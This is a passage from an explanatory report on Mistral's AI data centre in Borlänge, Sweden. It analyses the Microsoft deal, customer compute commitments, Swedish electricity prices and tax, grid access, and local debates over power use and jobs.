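Mistral needs the Swedish computers to train and run its own models, and it also wants to rent capacity to others through Mistral Compute. Mensch said in EcoDataCenter's release that the investment would lay the foundation for a European AI cloud for industry, public institutions and researchers. Lacroix later said Mistral was building so much because computing capacity was getting scarcer and the company wanted to secure it for its customers as well as itself.

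The split between training and serving customers can change from month to month. A training run may need most of a cluster for weeks, after which customers can use it. But Mistral can't easily take capacity back from paying customers, because it now sells guaranteed service. Its Priority Tier promises 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

Customers using models hosted by Mistral can choose whether their requests are processed in Europe or the United States. Because they choose a region rather than a country, a customer who chooses Europe could use Borlänge without having asked for Sweden. The Swedish site would also give Mistral another place in Europe to send work if a French site failed.

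It is harder to say how much of this demand already exists. Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and works with several governments. But Mistral wrote in August 2026 that most customers ran its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. These customers pay Mistral for models and support but don't need capacity in Borlänge. To fill its new clusters, Mistral has to persuade some of them to run their models there, find new customers, or sell capacity in bulk to another cloud company.

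### Microsoft's agreement

In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's GPU capacity in Europe for AI development and for its own cloud services. The companies called this a "multibillion dollar commitment" but, according to Blue Tech Wave, gave no exact amount, currency, duration or payment schedule. Mensch declined to give Reuters any details.

Reports differ on whether Microsoft's agreement with Mistral includes Sweden. In *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Dastin (2026) wrote for Reuters that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI* presented the Swedish investment as part of the agreement. In *Microsoft i miljardavtal med europeisk AI-utmanare*, the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) treated the investment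 as related background. Baxtel lists Microsoft as a customer in both countries.

In their joint statement, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) referred only to "Europe-based GPU infrastructure", without naming a country or site. But they mentioned Vera Rubin GPUs, which Mistral had already announced for Borlänge, whereas its French clusters use Blackwell. Swedish capacity is therefore a plausible part of the agreement, although Mistral could also install Vera Rubin at another site. Technology Magazine's version goes too far, because Mistral had committed itself to Borlänge five months earlier.

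Microsoft's commitment is large enough that it probably covers GPUs at other sites as well as Borlänge. "Multibillion" should mean at least $2 billion. To earn that from Borlänge alone in five years, Mistral would have to rent all 6,500 GPUs to Microsoft around the clock for about $7 an hour each. That would leave none for its own models or other customers, and Microsoft is supposed to get only part of the capacity. A longer contract or a larger cluster would lower the hourly price needed.

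The joint statement describes something closer to a large customer order than an investment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the deal involved no new stake in Mistral, though Microsoft already owns a small one. Dastin's headline, however, makes Microsoft sound like an investor, and Stanciuc (2026), under the same headline for The Next Web, wrote that Microsoft had agreed to "bankroll" much of the expansion.

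If Microsoft pays in advance, Mistral could use the money to buy GPUs for Borlänge. If Microsoft pays as it uses the GPUs, Mistral has to find the money first. A contract with Microsoft would still help Mistral borrow, because a bank would see it as reliable income, which a second limited recourse loan would depend on.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Nscale at Narvik in Norway, where its earlier commitment alone was worth $6.2 billion, Bloomberg reported. Mistral is one of several suppliers of extra capacity to Microsoft.

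### The August commitments

A month after the Microsoft agreement, Mistral announced European Compute Units, which let other companies reserve capacity years ahead. A customer commits to spending a certain amount over several years and can use it on any Mistral Compute product, from bare GPUs to finished models. Partners commit for around five years and can't leave early, according to Stanciuc's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026).

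The first five customers are:

- ASML
- Amadeus, a Spanish company that runs booking systems for the travel industry
- Capgemini, a French IT services company
- Caisse des Dépôts, a financial institution owned by the French state
- CMA CGM, a French shipping company

Mistral gets promised income it can show to lenders, and the customers get a claim on scarce computing capacity. The customers also take on much of the risk. If Mistral builds late, they may have to wait or look for capacity elsewhere, and if computing gets much cheaper within five years, they could be paying too much.

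The five orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look. ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder and benefits if the company grows. Caisse des Dépôts has political reasons to support a French supplier, and its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, called it an "imperative" for Europe to innovate without relying on foreign actors. Mistral has not published prices or quantities, so it is unclear how much of its planned capacity the orders cover.

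None of them is publicly tied to Borlänge. Mistral named no site and said the combined demand would help determine what it built and where, which suggests future data centres more than one already under construction. But the units aren't limited to new sites, so customers could use them in Borlänge once the data centre there opens. Fame Systems, a German IT company, linked the commitments to Mistral's target of 200 MW by the end of 2027, which would include the Swedish capacity. Fame Systems is a weak source for this, and Mistral's own announcement mentions only the target of up to 1 GW by 2030.

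### How European is the "European AI stack"?

The stack is not literally European at every stage from design to operation, although the two companies promised in February that it would be.

| Layer | Supplier or user | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Site, buildings and operation | EcoDataCenter | Sweden |
| Construction loan | Deutsche Bank | Germany |
| GPUs and racks | Nvidia | United States |
| Models | Mistral | France |
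| Other models on Mistral's platform | Z.ai, at first | China |
| Possible large user | Microsoft | United States |

The German loan is consistent with the claim, since Germany is in Europe. The chips are a problem for it because Nvidia, an American company, designs them, and they are the most important part of the data centre and probably the most expensive. Mistral also depends on Nvidia for new hardware, spare parts and much of the software that runs on the GPUs, and Nvidia owns shares in Mistral.

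Microsoft, an American customer, wouldn't own or run the computers in Borlänge, and its payments could help Mistral build more. But European companies can't use any GPU while Microsoft is renting it. If scarce capacity is the reason for building in Europe, the amount Microsoft has reserved matters, and neither company has disclosed it.

The promise to process and store data in Europe holds up better. Mistral's European service keeps inference in the region but allows limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere. The Chinese model, GLM-5.2, doesn't change this, because Mistral runs it on its own computers.

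The companies have since described their aim more modestly. In a joint interview with Mensch in July, Smith said the partnership would "combine American and European technology" and give customers continuous, assured access. *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026) noted that Microsoft offered the arrangement as one option among several, not as the standard choice for customers who want European control.

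Access had become a pressing concern by then, after the US government paused foreign access to two advanced models from the American company Anthropic in June 2026. A customer who uses an American model over the internet can lose it suddenly. Mistral's models would keep running in Borlänge after such a decision, because the company controls both the models and the computers. A ban on exporting Nvidia's chips would be more serious, but it would mainly stop Mistral from adding or replacing GPUs. Those already installed could keep working for years.

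## Why did Mistral choose Sweden?

Mensch has said Mistral chose Sweden because its electricity is low-carbon and relatively cheap. Both points are true, but France's electricity is low-carbon too, and Swedish tax may cancel the saving on price. The stronger reason, which he didn't mention, is probably that EcoDataCenter could offer a site with a permit and a grid connection in time for 2027. Such sites are scarce in much of Europe.

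Mensch told the Techarena conference on 11 February 2026 that Sweden had "access to clean energy, so low-carbon energy", Tech.eu reported. He added that Mistral worked with many European businesses and that sustainability was a big concern. He also mentioned price in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder summarised in *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*.

Neither company has published a list of other sites Mistral considered, so any comparison with the alternatives has to be reconstructed from public data. Mistral is expanding in both Sweden and France, so it didn't choose one over the other.

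### Low-carbon electricity

Sweden burns almost no fossil fuel to make electricity. It produced 167 TWh in 2025, according to *Energiåret 2025* (2026), a statistical review by the energy companies' trade association, Energiföretagen Sverige. Hydropower supplied 41% of this, nuclear power 27% and wind 23%. Most of the rest came from burning biofuels and waste, while gas, oil and coal together supplied about 0.2%.

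Nuclear power makes up more of the electricity mix around Borlänge than in Sweden as a whole. Sweden has four electricity price areas, SE1 to SE4 from north to south. Borlänge is in SE3, and euenergy.live's *Electricity prices Sweden* also places Älvdalen, further north in the same county, in that area. Nuclear power stations produced 60% of SE3's electricity in 2025. *Navigating the future of data centres in Sweden I*, by the law firm CMS, says nearly all Swedish electricity was renewable, but it counts nuclear power as renewable. Without nuclear, the share is just over 70%.

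France also has a low-carbon grid that relies heavily on nuclear power. Its grid operator, RTE, describes low-carbon generation as abundant and expects the surplus to last several years. Mistral seems to regard French electricity as clean enough, since its 200 MW target includes the French sites and, according to Linklaters, is for "decarbonised energy" only. Customers worried about emissions therefore have little reason to prefer Borlänge to the Paris region.

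Low-carbon electricity helps explain why Mistral didn't choose Germany or Poland, where power stations still burn a lot of coal and gas. It doesn't explain why Mistral chose Sweden over the few other countries that have it, including France, Norway and Finland.

Using more electricity in Sweden can also raise emissions elsewhere. The country produced about 32 TWh more than it used in 2025, and power lines connect it to Norway, Finland, Denmark, Lithuania, Poland and Germany. Sweden can't export the electricity that Mistral uses in Borlänge, some of which would have replaced coal or gas power abroad. The same is true of France's surplus, so this doesn't favour either country.

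### Electricity prices

Swedish electricity is cheap by European standards, but it costs more in Borlänge than further north. Much of the hydropower and wind power is in the north, while most of the people are in the south. When the lines between them can't carry enough electricity, prices in the south rise above those in the north.

| Area | Average market price per MWh, December 2025 |
|---|---|
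| Northern Norway (NO4), which includes Narvik | €27 |
| Northern Sweden (SE1 and SE2) | €29 |
| Finland | €36 |
| Central Sweden (SE3), which includes Borlänge | €47 |
| Central Norway (NO3) | €50 |
| Southern Norway (NO1, NO2 and NO5) | €66–70 |
| France | €63–69 (range of weekly averages) |

The Nordic prices are from *FSP Financial Power Futures December 2025* (2025), a notice from the energy exchange EEX. The French range is from *Nuläget på elmarknaden* (2026), the Swedish Energy Agency's monthly market review. In one week of that December, electricity was cheaper in France than in SE3.

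The ranking was similar for the whole of 2025. The average price was €61 per MWh in France, according to RTE, and about €41 in Finland, according to euenergy.live's *Electricity prices in Finland 2025*. AleaSoft, an energy forecasting company, puts the Nordic reference price, which is calculated without accounting for bottlenecks between areas, at just under €40. SE3 averaged roughly €45, judging by what households on hourly contracts paid.

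At those prices, running Mistral's 23 MW at full load for a year would cost about €3 million less in Borlänge than in France, before tax and network charges. The gap could be smaller by the time the site opens. At the end of 2025, electricity for delivery in 2027 was trading at €41 per MWh on the Nordic market, while French electricity for 2026 had fallen below €50. Nordic prices can also jump, as in January 2026, when the average in SE3 was around €100 per MWh.

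### Tax and network charges

Data centres in Sweden used to pay a reduced tax on electricity. The government introduced the relief for large sites in 2017 to attract investment, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft built or expanded there in the following years. In 2022 the National Audit Office criticised the policy because data centres didn't have to do anything in return, such as reuse their heat or adapt their power use to the needs of the grid.

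The government abolished the electricity tax relief for data centres on 1 July 2023. Since then, they have had no right to a deduction or refund, according to the tax agency's guidance, *Energiskatter*. The full rate fell from 43.9 to 36.0 öre per kilowatt-hour in January 2026, according to the agency's *Sänkt skatt på el 1 januari 2026*. In *Slopad indexering av energiskatten på el*, the government proposed keeping it at 36.0 öre in 2027, when the Borlänge site is due to open. Some municipalities, mostly in the north, have a lower rate for households and certain businesses, but Borlänge isn't one of them.

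The tax is about €32 per MWh, twice the difference between French and SE3 market prices in 2025. Before network charges, electricity is therefore more expensive in Borlänge than in France unless Mistral pays at least €16 per MWh in tax on its French electricity.

Finland also ended its tax relief for data centres on 1 July 2026, raising their electricity tax from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour (VATupdate, *Higher excise duty on electricity for data centers effective July 2026*, 2026). The Finnish government (2025) expected data centres to pay €47 million more a year. Even with the higher tax, electricity at 2025 market prices would cost about €63 per MWh in Finland, compared with €77 in Borlänge. Norway still has a reduced rate for large data centres, and its northern price area is among the cheapest in Europe. Blackridge Research expects Norway to gain from the Finnish change for this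 reason (*Finland Removes Data Center Power Tax Breaks*).

A large customer also pays network charges, which cover both the power it reserves and the electricity it uses. EcoDataCenter hasn't said what it pays in Borlänge, but at an illustrative €5 to €10 per MWh, the charges for Mistral's part would be €1 million to €2 million a year.

Mistral could have found cheaper electricity in northern Sweden, northern Norway or Finland, but electricity is a small part of the cost of a building full of GPUs. Spread over five years, the €1.2 billion would be €240 million a year. Swedish electricity tax on 23 MW is about €6.5 million a year, less than 3% of that, and moving to Finland would save roughly €3 million.

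This may be why Mistral accepted a tax that the industry says drives investors away. The trade association TechSverige argues in *Bygg Sverige starkt* (2026) that the tax leads directly to lost investment, and the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres says the loss of tax relief contributed to slower growth in Sweden. Both could be right about ordinary data centres, where the computers are cheaper and electricity is a larger share of the cost.

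### A site that could open in 2027

By February 2026, EcoDataCenter already had a permit, a zoning plan and a grid connection in Borlänge, and had started building. If the first halls are ready in mid-2027, the company will have finished them almost three years after buying the land. At the same pace, a developer starting in February 2026 would have finished around the end of 2028, even on an equally well-prepared former factory site.

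Getting power can take much longer elsewhere. EQT's *AI Has an Energy Problem. The Nordics Offer a Solution* reports waits of up to 13 years for a grid connection in parts of Europe's main data centre markets. It quotes Elisabeth Cremona, an analyst at the energy think tank Ember, who said grid availability now influenced the choice of location more than price or any other factor. EQT, an investment firm, has reasons to promote the region because it has a stake in a Nordic fibre network and manages a fund that later invested in Mistral.

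People who don't own Nordic networks have described the same shortage. Andrew Jay of the property consultancy CBRE told WIRED that scarce energy was "far and away the biggest constraining factor" outside the Nordic countries. Jouni Salonen, who recruits data centre investors for the government agency Business Finland, said developers now looked mainly for quick access to power. Both comments are in the article that Kritik Bakis copied. According to Climateer Invest (2026), Ireland blocked new data centres around Dublin from 2022 until December 2025, when it replaced the ban with strict rules on renewable energy and on-site generation.

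Sweden as a whole isn't especially quick, though. TechSverige complains that grid connections, building permits and environmental reviews can take several years, and that no single authority coordinates them. It wants a binding limit of 12 months and says Finland has a faster system. TechSverige wrote its report with EcoDataCenter, Google, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from shorter procedures. Still, the complaint suggests that Mistral's advantage came more from this site, where EcoDataCenter had already gone through these procedures, than from choosing Sweden.

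A good objection to this explanation is that Mistral needs only 23 MW, which is much easier to find than 250 MW, and it has already found another 10 MW near Paris. Scarcity of power is a stronger reason if Mistral wants to expand in Borlänge. In their announcement, the companies said the site offers "significant scalability", but they didn't say that Mistral had reserved any more of it.

### The Nordic boom, and why distance matters less

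Mistral's move to Sweden is part of a wider expansion of data centres in the Nordic countries. WIRED reported that more than 50 were under construction or soon to be developed there in March 2026. CBRE found that capacity was growing faster in the region than anywhere else in Europe, mostly because of neoclouds, which are companies that rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Nscale. In November 2026, Compute Forecast's *UK Based Downing Renewable Developments Head Towards an Expansion into Data Centers* reported that another developer was securing land and power for up to 500 MW of Nordic projects.

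European data centres used to cluster in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, close to customers who needed fast responses. A share-trading program can lose money if its order arrives a tiny fraction of a second late. Loading a web page may take many exchanges between the user's computer and the server, so even a modest delay adds up.

Distance matters less for AI work. During training, nearly all the urgent communication is between GPUs in the same building, and no user is waiting for an answer. The developer can copy the training data to the site beforehand.

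Running a finished model for users is more sensitive to distance than training it, but the delay is small compared with the time the model takes to answer. Borlänge is about 1,500 km from Paris. Light in an optical fibre would take about 15 milliseconds to cover that distance and back, and perhaps twice as long on a real cable route. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes three seconds to produce a 300-token answer, so an extra 30 milliseconds adds 1%. Distance could matter more for live speech, or for an AI agent that contacts a customer's system in Paris hundreds of times during one task.

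This tolerance suits how Mistral plans to use its computers. According to The Decoder, they will serve customers during the day and train new models at night.

### Other possible reasons

Sweden is in the EU, so the same data protection rules apply in Borlänge as in Paris. This gives Sweden no advantage over Finland, which is also in the EU, and only a small one over Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the same data protection law. Some public bodies might still prefer a site inside the EU.

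Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said at Techarena that political stability was one of Europe's main strengths and that Sweden's position on AI wouldn't change "tomorrow in a new tweet". Sweden's policy on data centres has been less steady. TechSverige says the government ended their tax relief after a very short and poorly prepared process, which damaged the country's reputation among investors.

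Few operators have run large, dense AI clusters for long, but EcoDataCenter has done so in Falun. EconoTimes' *Sweden’s Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*, citing the Guardian, reports that AI accounts for 70% of the computing power there. Mistral may have known the company's work through CoreWeave. This experience is a better reason for choosing EcoDataCenter than for choosing Sweden, but all of the operator's sites are in Sweden, so the two decisions were hard to separate.

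**Climate.** Cold air makes cooling cheaper. TechSverige points out that Stockholm has three months a year with an average temperature at or below freezing, while Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin have none. The saving is modest for Mistral because its chips can use warm cooling water. Even if the climate saved electricity equal to 10% of the computers' consumption, the saving would be worth only about €1.5 million a year at 2025 prices, including tax.

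Building in a second country protects Mistral from problems that affect only France, such as a local power shortage or a delayed building project. It also fits Mensch's argument at Techarena that Europe should think of itself as one market and that AI shouldn't belong to individual states. Sweden could also bring new customers, since its share of companies using AI is the second highest in the EU, after Denmark's. But the Swedish government wasn't among the five that The Decoder listed as Mistral's partners in February 2026.

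Of these, experience and spreading the risk probably mattered most, because Mistral could have found the right laws and a cold climate in several other places.

### Competition for Swedish electricity

The main argument against more data centres in Sweden is that other users need the power. Steelmakers and other industries want to replace fossil fuels with electricity, and the grid already has bottlenecks. Computer Weekly's *Nordic datacentre investments surge amid tightening licence rules* (2026) reported in June that strain on national grids was pushing Nordic governments towards tougher regulation.

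Mistral's part of Borlänge will hardly affect the national total. At full load its computers would use 0.2 TWh a year, about 0.15% of the electricity Sweden uses. The full campus would be much larger:

| User | Electricity per year |
|---|---|
| Mistral's 23 MW at full load | 0.2 TWh |
| The campus at 250 MW | 2.2 TWh |
| All data centres in Sweden, 2025 | 2.5 TWh |
| The campus at 600 MW | 5.3 TWh |
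| All data centres in Sweden, 2050 forecast | 9.7–16.9 TWh |

The national figures are from Svenska kraftnät, the grid operator, as cited by TechSverige. Svenska kraftnät published its forecast in 2024, before EcoDataCenter announced that the Borlänge campus might reach 600 MW. At full load, a campus of that size would use a third to a half of the electricity forecast for all Swedish data centres in 2050, so either many other planned sites won't be built or the forecast is too low.

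TechSverige replies that people exaggerate the problem. It notes that in all of Svenska kraftnät's scenarios, data centres would use less electricity than the grid loses in transmission. This is a fair point about the national total, but it doesn't answer the complaint about local capacity, because a single campus can use up the spare capacity on a regional grid even if the country has plenty of electricity. Dalarna is already seeing one of Sweden's largest expansions of data halls, according to the research institute RISE's *Conference in Falun* (2026), and needs careful planning to meet the demand.

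The decline of older industries has freed some electricity for new users, including in Borlänge. Swedish pulp and paper mills used 23.6 TWh in 2000 and 17.0 TWh in 2024, according to Energiföretagen Sverige. That fall of 6.6 TWh is more than twice what all the country's data centres used in 2025.

The industry also argues that data centres can help the power system. Their backup batteries can respond within seconds when the grid needs support, and some companies sign long contracts that help finance new power stations. TechSverige credits such contracts with more than 780 MW of new Swedish wind power for Amazon and more than 600 MW for Google. EcoDataCenter hasn't announced battery support for the grid or a contract of this kind for Borlänge.

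### Google's project in the north

Google plans a much larger and more controversial data centre at Torsboda, near Sundsvall in northern Sweden. It would use more electricity than Stockholm, according to Tageblatt's *Wird Schweden zur digitalen Google-Kolonie?* (2026). In August 2026 the municipal councils of Sundsvall and Timrå approved the sale of the land with few votes against. Supporters expected thousands of jobs and pointed out that nobody else had wanted the site. Elsewhere in the country, people worried about how much electricity it would use and about Google's influence.

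The debate was already heated before that vote. In June the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet wrote of an "AI uprising" against data centres. According to a summary by the research centre Digital Futures, a researcher named Furberg told the paper that Sweden's cool climate, stable grid and opportunities for heat reuse suited data centres, but that AI's overall effect on the environment depended on what people used it for.

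Mistral's project is less exposed to these objections because it is far smaller and the company is European. But Google's site is better placed for electricity supply. Torsboda is in the SE2 price area, which often has more power than the lines south can carry. Electricity prices there were negative for nearly 8% of hours in 2025, more than in any other price area in Europe. Borlänge is south of that bottleneck, where extra demand is harder to supply.

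### Jobs

Data centres employ few people for the electricity they use. The estimate of 200 long-term jobs in Borlänge is less than one per megawatt of the planned campus. At that ratio, thousands of permanent jobs at Torsboda would require several thousand megawatts, so supporters there are probably also counting construction workers and suppliers.

TechSverige says critics should count those jobs too. It cites a study by the consultancy IHS Markit, which found that Meta's data centre in Luleå supported an average of 1,461 jobs a year from 2011 to 2018. That period includes years of construction, so the average doesn't show how many jobs lasted. TechSverige also argues that Swedish industry needs computing power to stay competitive, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a count of jobs at the site.

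A few hundred jobs may still be better than an empty site for a town that has lost a large employer. Salonen said Finnish municipalities were "very anxious for investment", and the councils near Torsboda seem to have felt the same. In Gävle and Sandviken, east of Borlänge, the municipalities and Microsoft have set up a nine-month course to train local people for data centre work.

### Are operators hoarding power?

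Kevin Restivo, CBRE's director of data centre research, told WIRED that some operators of very large data centres were hoarding sites and power they didn't yet need, partly to keep them from competitors. If he is right, some of the shortage that makes sites like Borlänge valuable is artificial, and factories may be waiting for grid capacity that nobody is using.

Restivo didn't name EcoDataCenter, but the company expects to have access at launch to about ten times as much power as the computers in its first two buildings need. Developers often secure power years before they can use it, so that alone isn't evidence of hoarding. TechSverige's report describes EcoDataCenter's investments as based on signed customer contracts, "not on speculation", but Mistral is the only customer the company has announced for Borlänge.

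There is no public record of how much of its reserved power each site uses, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping power for future buildings or hoarding it. TechSverige has proposed a real-time national map of available and planned grid capacity. It would help outsiders tell the difference if it also showed how much power each customer had reserved and used.
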